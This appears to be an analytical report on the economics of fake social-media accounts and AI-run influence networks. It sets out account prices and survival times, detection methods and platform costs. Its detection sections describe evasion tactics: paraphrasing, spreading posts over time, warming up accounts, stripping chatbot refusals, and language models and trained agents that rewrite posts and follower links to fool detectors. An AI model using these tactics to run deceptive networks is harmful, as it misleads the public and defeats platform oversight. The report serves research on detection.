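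Stronger demand and better defences can both raise account prices. The Cambridge researchers interpret higher prices before elections as a sign of demand, while NATO StratCom's latest report treats higher prices partly as a sign of better defences. Sales figures would help to separate the two, because extra demand raises the number of accounts sold and better defences lower it, but the index records only prices and stock.

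### How long purchased accounts last

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest NATO StratCom experiment, which ran from September to November 2025. The team published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, then bought engagement for them from ten commercial providers. For €252 they received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. (The report's summary gives the same €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements, for which the main text lists €130 for the advertisements and €121 for comments.)

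The researchers identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered the engagement and checked whether they still existed five weeks after the purchase. Platforms had removed 50.4% on average, by far the highest rate in the series, compared with 13% in 2024.

These results allow a rough estimate of survival time. If an account faces the same risk of removal every day, the share left after *t* days is e^(−*t*/*D*), and therefore

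***D* = −*t* / ln(share left)**

On X, 18% of the accounts remained after 35 days, which implies a survival time of about 20 days. The last column of the table gives the survival time for each platform, calculated the same way.

| Platform | Price of an account, euro cents | Accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks | Implied survival time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% | 11 days |
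| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% | 20 days |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% | 44 days |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% | 44 days |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% | 71 days |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% | 140 days |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% | over 800 days |

The TikTok estimate shouldn't be taken literally, since it projects more than two years from five weeks in which almost nothing happened. The report also gives two figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. The other estimates have weaknesses too. The researchers started counting at the purchase, when the accounts might already have been months old. Platforms may catch careless accounts early and leave the rest alone, and the survivors would then last longer than a constant risk implies. An account may also lose its reach while it still exists. That ends its survival time as defined here, but it would not show up in this test.

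These accounts were built to deliver likes and comments in bulk. Accounts used to post opinions behave differently and may be harder to find. Removing an account also doesn't always remove the engagement it delivered. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place.

User reports made only a modest difference. No platform removed more than a quarter of the accounts the researchers reported, though this was better than in the NATO StratCom COE's first experiment, when more than 95% of reported accounts were still active three weeks later.

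The price of an account, spread over its implied survival time, is below 0.3 euro cents a day on every platform except VKontakte, where it is about 6.5 cents. Basic accounts are so cheap that removing them barely affects the operator's budget. Losing an account matters more when someone has invested in it.

### Survival times of 2, 20 and 200 days

The $2 in the mining example pays for a fictional resident's profile, while a basic account costs a few cents. For three kinds of account, the table adds the opening cost to the example's other costs, which are about $0.40 a day when AI writes the text. The warmed-up resident is prepared for 30 days at $0.30 a day, so its opening cost rises from $2 to $11.

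| Cost per account-day | 2 days | 20 days | 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic account (*a* = $0.10) | $0.45 | $0.41 | $0.40 |
| Fictional resident (*a* = $2) | $1.40 | $0.50 | $0.41 |
| Fictional resident after warm-up (*a* = $11) | $5.90 | $0.95 | $0.46 |

A platform that cuts the resident's survival time from 200 days to 20 raises the operator's cost by 9 cents a day, or about a fifth. Cutting it from 20 days to 2 adds another 90 cents and nearly triples the daily cost. Quick removal therefore costs an operator far more than thorough removal months later. Between NATO StratCom's last two experiments, the share of accounts removed rose from 13% to 50%. By the formula above, that corresponds to a fall in survival time from roughly 250 days to 50, which adds only about 3 cents a day to the cost of a $2 account.

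If each account lasts two days, the firm would have to open about 3,000 accounts to keep 100 fake residents active for 60 days. People in a small town would notice that many new accounts arguing about mining, and the calculation leaves out this drawback of short survival times.

A firm that warms up an account is betting that the account will last longer. The warmed-up resident costs 5.5 times as much to open, so it must last at least 5.5 times as long to be worthwhile. Preparation that extends survival from 2 days to 20 cuts the daily cost from $1.40 to $0.95. If the unprepared account would have lasted 20 days anyway, extending that to 200 days saves only 4 or 5 cents a day, and the firm has to pay for a month of preparation before the campaign starts.

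### Which inputs AI agents make cheaper

CAPTCHAs were already cheap to solve. In 2014 human solvers charged $0.70 per thousand, or 0.07 cents each, and were right more than 95% of the time. An agent that solved them for free would save less than 1% of the price of a 10-cent phone verification. CAPTCHAs can still slow an operator down. In the Twitter study, 92% of the registration attempts that triggered a CAPTCHA failed, and sellers got their accounts by trying repeatedly. An agent with a high success rate would remove that delay.

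The NATO StratCom team automated registration on TikTok and YouTube without meeting a CAPTCHA, while X and Instagram usually required one. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended the automatically created accounts. VKontakte accepted registrations only through its mobile app, which the team's software could not operate. The team noted that automating the app would require AI-enabled control of a phone, which agents are starting to provide.

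The larger savings are in building a persona. According to Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, an operator can generate thousands of images or hundreds of videos for €10. Their test used GPT-4o for the text and an image service that kept a fictional person's appearance consistent. Once they had set up the system, it posted to every platform in the experiment without human involvement.

Warm-up becomes cheaper for the same reason. Two actions a day for 30 days would cost about $1.30 with a browser agent on a cheap model, at the previous section's rate of 2.15 cents per message. A person spending three minutes a day on the account over the same period would cost about $8 at Musser's average wage. If agents cut a day of warm-up in the mining example from 30 cents to 10, the opening cost would fall from $11 to $5, and the account would have to last only 2.5 times as long as an unprepared one. Operators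 who could not afford to give every account a history might then do so, weakening one of the signals platforms use to judge new accounts.

Agents do not produce phone numbers, home internet addresses or physical phones, but they may reduce the need for followers. In a chapter of the NATO StratCom report, the analysis firm Cyabra finds that newer AI-run accounts increasingly comment under posts by journalists and influencers, who already have audiences. When an account gets its readers this way, its operator loses less if the platform removes it.

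## How are coordinated networks detected?

How long a fake account survives depends largely on how soon the platform connects it to the rest of its network. A platform can make that connection when someone registers the account, when software scores its behaviour or compares it with other accounts, or when a person investigates.

### Checks at registration

Software compares a new account's phone number, email address, device and internet connection with those of earlier registrations, then accepts the account, asks for more proof or refuses it. To pass, an operator has to buy details that look unrelated, at the prices given in the previous section. A language model's writing ability makes little difference at this stage because the account hasn't posted anything yet.

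If an investigator finds a fake account after the platform has accepted it, they can use the signup records to look for others created from the same device or address.

### Judging one account at a time

A classifier is software trained on accounts that people have labelled genuine or fake. It scores one account at a time, based on the account's profile, posts, activity and connections. Botometer, a well-known classifier for Twitter, uses more than 1,000 features and gives scores from 0 to 5. Whoever uses the classifier chooses the score at which to act.

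Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy in several ways. Suppose a classifier flags 50 accounts, and 40 of them belong to the mining firm's network of 100. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, is 80%. Its recall, the share of fake accounts that it flags, is 40%. The F1 score, here 0.53, combines the two and is high only if both are. Another measure, AUC, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5.

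Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested how much classifiers depend on text. On 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, a classifier that used only features such as account age, follower counts and the form of the username had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used only the biography and a single post. Katyal then edited the bots' posts so that their links, hashtags and mentions resembled those in human posts. On held-out accounts, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the AUC of the classifier that used account features hardly changed.

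It could hardly have changed, since the edits didn't alter account ages or follower counts. The dataset also looks easy to classify. About 46% of the genuine accounts had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, so many of the genuine accounts probably belonged to prominent people. An account belonging to an ordinary resident of a mining town would be harder to tell from a fake one.

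To avoid this kind of detection, an operator has to make each account look ordinary by itself, with a complete profile, some followers and a plausible history. Operators warm up accounts for this reason, and Katyal acknowledges that patiently built accounts would defeat detection features based on account age.

### Comparing accounts with each other

Coordination detection looks for accounts that are more alike than unrelated people should be. A common version of the method, which *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) applied to retweets, has five steps:

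1. Record what each account shared, such as links, hashtags or other people's posts.
2. Give rare items more weight. If *n* of the *N* accounts shared an item, one common formula sets its weight at ln(1 + *N*/*n*). Multiply this by the number of times the account shared the item.
3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of accounts.
4. Keep only the links between accounts whose similarity is improbably high.
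5. Extract the clusters of accounts that the remaining links connect.

The usual measure in step 3 is cosine similarity. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two accounts' weighted scores for item *i*, then

**similarity = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²)**

The result is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if they share the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose 1,000 accounts discuss the town's affairs. Alice and Ben are two of the mining firm's fictional residents, and Carla and Dev are real people. Each of the four has shared two or three items, none more than once.

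| Item | Accounts that shared it | Weight | Alice | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council notice | 500 | 1.10 | yes | | yes | yes |
| Football result | 250 | 1.61 | | yes | yes | yes |
| Bakery's web page | 20 | 3.93 | | | yes | |
| Lost-dog appeal | 20 | 3.93 | | | | yes |
| Obscure blog post praising the mine | 4 | 5.53 | yes | yes | | |

Without the weights, Carla and Dev look most alike, with a similarity of 0.67 compared with 0.50 for Alice and Ben. Alice and Ben share only the blog post, so with the weights, the top of the formula is 5.53² and the bottom is 5.63 × 5.76, which raises their similarity to 0.94. Carla and Dev's falls to 0.20, and every other pair scores 0.10 or less. If the software keeps links above 0.5, only Alice and Ben remain connected, and they form a cluster of two.

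Real software would ignore all four accounts, because one shared blog post could easily be a coincidence. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* excluded accounts with fewer than ten retweets and kept only the most suspicious 0.5% of links.

A fixed cut-off like this can mislead, because very active accounts share many popular items by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the similarity between two accounts with what chance would produce. In effect, the method shuffles the shared items among the accounts, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity roughly the same, and records how similar two accounts of given activity levels become. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance produced a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for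 the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

The researchers tested eight variants on nine operations that a platform had already identified. The best variant had an average AUC of about 0.75, but its results differed widely between operations. It separated a Venezuelan operation's accounts from genuine ones almost perfectly and scored 0.97 on the Cuban operation. On one of the Iranian operations it scored 0.34, meaning it usually ranked genuine accounts as more suspicious than the operation's. Only about half of the roughly 9,800 accounts in the nine operations passed the activity filters, and the rest were never ranked because they had shared too little to compare.

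Detection produces a list of clusters that deserve attention, some of which may be fan clubs, activists or news aggregators. In *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), 49,333 users had some similarity to another user. Pruning the weaker links left 11 substantial clusters containing 542 accounts, or 1.1% of those users. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) adapted the method to a video platform and pruned especially strictly to avoid accusing genuine users.

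To avoid detection, an operator must keep the accounts from resembling each other more than unrelated accounts do. This conflicts with a common purpose of these networks, which is to have many accounts promote the same thing at the same time.

### Human investigation and the fox8 network

Investigators start from a suspicious cluster, a tip or an odd phrase, and look for connections that detection software wasn't designed to find. They can identify more of the accounts, work out what the network is for and sometimes learn who operates it. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early case involving a language model, the "fox8" network on Twitter.

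Careless operators sometimes posted ChatGPT's refusals, which often contained the phrase "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer then searched for accounts that linked to any of the three and found 1,140.

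The three websites shared more features than the accounts that promoted them. Two of the domains were registered on 8 February 2023 and the third the next day. All three sites used the same IP address and apparently the same design, copied articles from established outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The accounts used stolen selfies, mostly promoted cryptocurrency and followed one another. Any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group that had posted the same phrase.

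Existing detectors did badly. At a threshold of 2.5, Botometer's recall was close to zero, which is unsurprising because it was trained before ChatGPT came out. A detector that used only text looked promising on the researchers' own sample, but it flagged 815 of 1,986 random accounts. When the researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few seemed suspicious.

Yang and Menczer expected that methods for detecting coordination could find the fox8 accounts through their shared links and hashtags. They also predicted that operators would start filtering out refusals or use models that don't refuse. Searching for one telltale phrase catches only careless operators, because a simple keyword filter can remove it. To hide the connections between the websites, the operators would have had to host them separately and register their domains over a longer period.

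### The 2024 experiments on both sides

*What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested language models both to detect bot accounts and to disguise them, using two collections of labelled Twitter accounts, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22.

One study trained models to detect bots using 1,000 labelled accounts. Separate versions used the profile, the posts and the follower network, and a majority vote decided the result. The best version, based on ChatGPT, beat the strongest earlier detector's F1 score by 2.6% on TwiBot-20 and 9.1% on TwiBot-22. ChatGPT did much worse without training on the labelled accounts.

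To disguise the bots, the models rewrote their posts, in one version revising them repeatedly in response to a classifier's score. The models also suggested which accounts a bot should follow or unfollow. These changes cut the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. The largest drop came from changing whom the bots followed, and occurred in a detector that relies on the follower network. Rewriting posts hurt that detector less, but it cut another's accuracy from 75.5% to about 65%. The detectors built on language models held up better, losing 2.3% on average.

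Feng and colleagues edited records in a dataset, so neither platforms nor users could react to the altered accounts. The models are also long out of date. But the experiments showed early on that an operator could use AI to alter an account's connections as well as its wording.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The newest classifiers look nearly perfect on familiar data. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) presents one that combines profiles, behaviour and estimates of whether AI wrote the posts. It had 98% precision and 99% recall on the fox8 accounts and an equal number of genuine ones. It had 96% precision and 99.5% recall on BotSim-24, a dataset from a simulated network run by language models. Several older detectors failed on BotSim-24. One found fewer than 10% of the bots, and another found nearly all of them only by flagging almost every account.

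In both tests, however, the researchers split one dataset at random, so they trained the classifier on some of a network's accounts and tested it on the rest. Profile information alone did as well as the full system on fox8 and slightly better on BotSim-24. Profiles may be a shortcut here, because fox8 biographies commonly mention cryptocurrency and the dataset's genuine accounts were collected years before ChatGPT. A classifier could learn those differences without learning much about deception. *CSC* (2026), which presents a different detector, uses BotSim-24 only as a side check because the dataset is based on Reddit and doesn't fit software designed for Twitter data.

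Detection results are much worse on unseen networks. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social platform with 225 recruited participants and 80 bots. The bots had learned through trial and error when to post, follow and like in order to spread opinions without being caught, so the experiment tests adaptive behaviour more than AI writing.

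| Detector | Accounts tested | Had it trained on the same network? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | fox8 | yes | 98% | 99% |
| TRACE-Bot | BotSim-24 | yes | 96% | 99.5% |
| BotBuster, a conventional classifier | adaptive bots | no | 56% | 60% |
| Mistral 24B, a language model given examples | adaptive bots | no | 51% | 95% |
| Participants' combined reports | adaptive bots | no | 67% | 51% |

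A detector that flagged every account in this test had a precision of 51%, so the language model's high recall is worth almost nothing. The participants were more precise, but nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. Training on data from the experiment raised another language model's F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75, but a platform facing a new network wouldn't yet have such data.

In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied detection using 20 state-backed Twitter campaigns, training detectors on 12 and holding back eight. They also built simulated agents that chose the emotion, type and timing of each post, while a separate model wrote the text. Most detectors had the most trouble with agents that had been trained to evade a detector beforehand. The F1 scores come from test sets that were half fake and half genuine, where guessing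 scores about 0.5.

| Detector | Familiar campaigns | Unseen state actor | Agents trained to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, which reads one account's posts | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Fused graph, which compares accounts' behaviour | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| IOHunter, which combines comparison and text | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| IO-AI, trained against simulated agents | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The four detectors perform almost equally well on familiar campaigns, so those results are a poor guide to how a detector will handle a new one. Methods that compare accounts work better on new campaigns than a method that reads one account's posts. IO-AI, the researchers' own detector, had an advantage in the last column because it had trained against agents of that kind. When the researchers trained new agents to evade the finished detector, it still caught about four-fifths of them. It also wrongly flagged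 about 10% of genuine accounts, which would be about a million people on a platform with ten million users.

### Which signals survive cheap text

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) is the clearest test of individual signals. It combined real messages from 195 public Telegram channels, mostly about war and geopolitics, with fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels written by a language model. Nothing was posted to Telegram. Each fictional channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed the campaign's message.

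Copied wording was the easiest signal to remove. A detector for identical text perfectly identified campaigns that copied their messages, but it did no better than chance once each channel paraphrased the message. A detector for shared links worked equally well until the campaign stopped including links.

Timing becomes a less dependable signal of coordination when accounts spread out their posts. A synchrony detector had an AUC of at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, but only about 0.5, no better than chance, when they spread the posts over six hours. Operators who don't need a sudden burst of activity can weaken this signal with any scheduling software, while cheap text has no effect on it.

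Detection based on similarity of meaning held up longer. Software that compared what posts meant, even across English and Russian, found every campaign in which each channel published four message posts a day. With one vaguer post a day, the AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. An operator who cuts back from four posts a day to one needs four times as many accounts to publish the same number of messages. This roughly quadruples the cost when text is almost free and accounts make up nearly all of the expense.

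Tian and Rizoiu found a similar conflict between reach and concealment. Agents trained only to gain engagement learned to retweet emotional posts about once a minute, as the archived campaigns had. This training made them easier for a fixed detector to catch, raising its score from 0.73 to 0.92. Agents rewarded for both engagement and evasion could still gain some engagement while avoiding detection.

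Shared infrastructure can reveal a coordinated network, however well a language model writes the posts. Keeping phones, internet addresses and web hosting separate costs money, and one lapse can link many accounts. Account creation dates are also useful evidence because rewording posts doesn't change them, but operators can buy older accounts. Most accounts in the fox8 network were more than seven years old, even though the websites they promoted were new.

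A common goal is the hardest thing for a network to give up, because it has to promote something. Handing the work to AI agents may not hide the coordination either, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that agents reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns even without direct human control. But genuine users have common goals too. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set their meaning-based detector to catch 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, it also flagged 17% of genuine channels. It wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, but a platform that used such a detector could silence particular political communities.

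### Why reported accuracy is hard to trust

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need to know which accounts are fake. This knowledge, called ground truth, is rarely available. Most studies rely on accounts that a platform has already removed, so they measure how well a detector finds the kind of network that the platform could already find.

Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 fake accounts and has identified 400 of them. A new detector finds 380 of the 400, so researchers report a recall of 95%. If it finds only 60 of the other 600, its true recall is 44%. Those 60 correct detections would also count as errors, because the accounts are labeled genuine. Measured recall can therefore be far too high while measured precision is too low, and researchers could not detect either mistake from the data.

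The labels also don't show which accounts within an operation worked together, as Silva and colleagues point out. The choice of genuine accounts for comparison matters too, because a detector can succeed by recognising a topic or a period instead of coordination. Asking people to label accounts doesn't solve the problem, since Yang and Menczer found that even experts could not easily judge fox8 accounts one at a time.

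Tian and Rizoiu's study also relies on old data, from campaigns that Twitter disclosed between October 2018 and February 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Twitter ended free research access to its data in 2023, which made newer networks harder to study. Academic detectors also work mostly from public posts and profiles, without the login addresses and device records that platforms hold. Platforms may therefore detect networks better than the published detectors do, but outsiders can't check whether this is true.

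Planting artificial campaigns, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, provides exact ground truth about those campaigns, but it doesn't guarantee that they resemble real ones or that the surrounding accounts are all genuine. When the researchers simulated the surrounding channels with a language model, every detector failed. The meaning-based detector, which had been perfect against the same kind of campaign in real data, had an AUC of about 0.6. The simulated channels were so alike that this detector rated them about 40 times as coordinated as the real ones. The researchers warn that real platforms could also become more uniform as more genuine users write with AI.

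## What does detection cost the platforms?

No platform publishes what it spends on finding fake accounts or what it costs to remove one network. The public figures cover either broader spending, such as a company's whole safety budget, or activity, such as the number of accounts removed. They still allow rough estimates of most of a platform's costs: automated screening, human review, investigations, appeals, genuine users lost by mistake, and harm from the fake accounts it misses.

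### What a safety budget includes

Facebook said it had spent $13 billion on safety and security since the 2016 US election and had 40,000 people working in those areas, including outside contractors who moderate content (Wagner, 2021). In October 2024, a Meta representative told Canada's parliament that the company still had 40,000 people on this work and had invested more than $50 billion since 2016 (openparliament.ca, 2024).

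If both totals are in US dollars and count the same things, Meta spent about $37 billion in three years, or $12 billion a year. That is $300,000 a year per worker, so either much of the money went to things other than wages or the company widened its definition of what counts. The budget presumably also covers policing everything else that Meta's rules prohibit, from terrorism to drug sales.

These figures give an upper limit on the average cost of removing a fake account. Facebook removed about 3.5 billion of them in 2025, so if Meta had spent the whole $12 billion on removing them, the average would have been about $3.40. If a twentieth of the budget went to fake accounts, which is a guess, the average would be 17 cents, about twice the price of the cheapest phone verifications. But the average isn't very informative, because software removes most fake accounts for almost nothing, while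 a few networks take up weeks of an expert's time.

### Accounts removed and accounts remaining

The number of fake accounts Facebook removes each year has varied widely. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) lists 6.5 billion in both 2019 and 2021, 2.6 billion in 2023 and 4.3 billion in 2024. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, these totals include personal profiles made for a business or a pet, and exclude the millions of sign-up attempts that the company blocks every day. They therefore don't measure how many deceptive accounts there are, or how many people run them. A better filter at registration would lower the total, and a large spam campaign would raise it.

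Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it removed 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and that its systems found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. The percentage is a share of the accounts Meta caught, so it excludes fake accounts that neither Meta nor any user noticed.

The best figure for the fake accounts that remain comes from the company itself. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. On a service with two billion daily users, 5% would be 100 million accounts.

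The two figures give another rough estimate of survival time. If the number of fakes is steady, their average lifetime is the number present divided by the number removed each day. Facebook removed about 12 million a day in that quarter, so 100 million fakes would last about eight days on average. Meta often catches fake accounts within minutes, so the ones that get through must last much longer than eight days. This is consistent with the 71 days implied by NATO StratCom's test on Facebook, which included only accounts that had survived long enough to deliver an order. The estimate leaves out fakes that don't log in every day, and Meta may not define a fake account the same way in both figures.

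X's totals are hard to compare even with each other. In the UK Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), X's Wifredo Fernández said the company had suspended 799 million accounts for spam and platform manipulation in 2024. A month later, his *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (2026) gave 465.9 million for the year to September 2024, and 282.6 million for the following year under the heading "Multiple Accounts and Coordination". If the first two figures agree, X suspended at least 333 million accounts in the last three months of 2024, which is more than the third figure for a full year that includes those months. The categories must therefore differ, and the apparent fall is not evidence that X has fewer fake accounts or is removing fewer.

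### Reviewers and investigators

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation teams every six months and to publish error rates for their automated systems (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*). TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today (2026). Software made 94.1% of TikTok's roughly 104 million removals without human review. At $15 an hour, the wage in the earlier moderation example, 3,738 full-time moderators would cost about $112 million a year.

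Most of that money pays for judging individual videos, which is a poor way to find a network whose posts break no rules. Language also limits detection. The Danish study *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* found that LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators, and that Facebook and Instagram shared six such moderators per million Danish users.

Investigators work on far fewer cases. At the same UK hearing, Meta's David Agranovich said the company had taken down more than 250 coordinated networks from over 70 countries, and TikTok's Ali Law gave a figure of 38 for the previous six months. Fernández had no figure for X. Agranovich said that identifying and removing a network takes from hours to weeks.

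The six networks in Meta's report for the first half of 2026 had 2,154 Facebook and Instagram accounts between them, an average of 359 each. If an investigator costs $100 an hour, an investigation of an average network that takes one person a day costs $800, or about $2.20 per account. One that takes five people two weeks costs $40,000, or about $111 per account, more than 50 times what the mining firm pays for a new fictional resident. The wage and team sizes are invented, but they suggest that a platform could easily spend more on investigating accounts than an operator spends on replacing them.

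Investigations also have lasting benefits. Agranovich said that Meta trains its automated systems on the networks it removes, so that later versions are cheaper to catch. Meta also bans the people and organisations responsible and passes evidence to other companies and to governments, which can impose sanctions or bring charges.

### Mistakes, appeals and lost users

Law compared removing a network to a dawn police raid, in which officers need enough evidence to arrest everyone at once. TikTok requires high certainty because the posts may be harmless, and a mistake could silence genuine political debate.

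Platforms publish little about how often they enforce their rules wrongly. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content. This figure is much lower because it divides the mistakes by everything users posted, most of which Meta never acted on. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. A software bug later temporarily more than doubled false positives.

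None of these figures is specific to fake accounts. If one in a thousand of the accounts Facebook removed in the last quarter of 2025 belonged to a genuine user, 1.1 million people lost their accounts.

Some suspended users will appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about posts and accounts in the DSA's first two years. Reviewing those cases would have cost about $63 million if each took five minutes and reviewers earned $15 an hour, not counting unsuccessful appeals. Users can also take a dispute to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) lists recently suspended accounts among the disputes it accepts.

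Losing a user costs a platform more than reviewing their appeal. Meta earned $196.2 billion from advertising in 2025. If it had about 3.5 billion daily users across its apps, each brought in about $56 that year, or 45 times the cost of a five-minute review. The $56 measures the company's loss and excludes the user's.

### One billion accounts

Even a very accurate test for fake accounts flags many genuine ones when almost all accounts are genuine. Suppose a platform has one billion accounts, 1% of them fake, and its test catches 99% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine accounts. The test flags 9.9 million of the 10 million fakes, but also 9.9 million of the 990 million genuine accounts, so half of the accounts it flags are genuine.

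In general, if *π* is the share of accounts that are fake, *s* the share of fakes that the test catches and *f* the share of genuine users it wrongly flags, then

**precision = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)**

If only 0.1% of accounts were fake, about 9% of the accounts flagged by the same test would be fake. For 99% of flagged accounts to be fake when 1% of all accounts are, the test could flag no more than one genuine user in 10,000.

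Few tests are that good, so a platform can require a second kind of evidence. Suppose it removes a flagged account only if the account also appears to be coordinating with others. Silva and colleagues could compare only about half of the accounts in known operations, so a strict coordination test might identify half of the flagged fakes and, say, 1% of the flagged genuine users as coordinating. A looser test, like Antonakaki and Ioannidis's meaning-based detector, might identify 80% of the flagged fakes and 17% of the flagged genuine users.

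| Rule for removal | Fakes removed | Fakes missed | Genuine users removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 9.9 million | 0.1 million | 9.9 million | 50% |
| First test and strict coordination test | 4.95 million | 5.05 million | 99,000 | 98% |
| First test and loose coordination test | 7.92 million | 2.08 million | 1.68 million | 82% |

Losing the 9.9 million genuine users, at $56 each, would cost about $550 million in advertising revenue over a year. The strict rule cuts that to less than $6 million, but it leaves half of the fakes in place. It misses accounts that work alone, accounts that rarely post, and networks whose operators have paid to keep their accounts apart. Those operators probably include some of the most capable.

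The table also assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Activists who post the same link all day may fail both tests, and the rule would then remove more genuine users than the table shows.

X uses a less drastic rule. According to Fernández's letter, a high score triggers automatic action and a lower one sends the case to a person. X sets the thresholds according to how serious a missed violation would be and how easily it could reverse a mistake. Having people spend five minutes on each of the 19.8 million accounts that the first test flagged would cost about $25 million.

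### The price of an AI reviewer

A language model could do some of that work. These estimates use the same cheap and mid-priced models and late-2026 prices as the operator's calculation. The amounts of text are assumptions. A quick check by the cheap model reads 5,000 tokens, enough for a profile and several dozen posts, writes 300, and costs $0.00065. A detailed check by the mid-priced model reads 100,000 tokens of account history, writes 5,000, and costs $0.25.

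| Accounts reviewed | Quick check, cheap model | Detailed check, mid-priced model | Five minutes by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one billion | $650,000 | $250 million | $1.25 billion |
| The 19.8 million flagged by the first test | $13,000 | $5 million | $25 million |
| A pre-filtered 0.1% (one million) | $650 | $250,000 | $1.25 million |

Running a quick check on all one billion accounts every week would cost about $34 million a year. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, so money is not the main obstacle. Filtering the accounts first would save nearly all of the cost, but a filter that selects one million accounts for checking can include at most a tenth of the 10 million fakes.

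A platform must pay to check every account, including the real ones. On the mining firm's chosen platform, which has ten million users, a quick daily AI check would cost $6,500 a day, about 100 times what the firm spends on its whole network. But the same check also covers every other operator's accounts. If 1% of the platform's accounts were fake, it would cost 6.5 cents a day per fake, compared with the 60 cents the firm spends to run one. Screening costs less per fake than running one as long as more than about one account in 900 is fake.

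That comparison covers only the cost of screening. Cheap screening as imprecise as the language model in La Gatta and colleagues' experiment would wrongly flag many genuine accounts and fill the appeals queue.

Meta has had more success with language models elsewhere. It credits them with reducing adult nudity from about 0.10% of what people viewed on Facebook to about 0.07% in six months. But nudity is visible in the post itself, and a fake account's posts may show no sign that its identity is false. An operator can also run a similar model on its drafts and rewrite whatever looks suspicious. The platform's advantage is its private data, which the operator can't inspect.

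AI therefore saves an operator its writers' wages, but it saves a platform only the cost of initially reviewing each account. The platform still has to be sure an account is fake before acting against it, and cheaper tokens do not reduce the cost of removing a real person's account by mistake.

### Who pays for the fakes that remain

A platform that counts only its own losses will tolerate more fakes than the public would want. Suppose it removes an account when the expected harm of leaving it exceeds the expected cost of a mistake. If *p* is the probability that the account is bad, *H* the harm it would do and *C* the cost of removing a genuine user, the company acts when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

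***p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)**

PPC Land reports that Meta must be 95% certain before it bans an advertiser for fraud. If Meta is minimizing its expected losses, that threshold treats wrongly banning an honest advertiser as if it were 19 times as costly as keeping a dishonest one. If Meta bore only a tenth of the harm that fraud causes, a figure invented for illustration, counting all of the harm would lower the threshold to about 66%. The 95% rule applies to advertisers, who pay Meta directly. Meta has less to lose by removing ordinary fake accounts, which do not.

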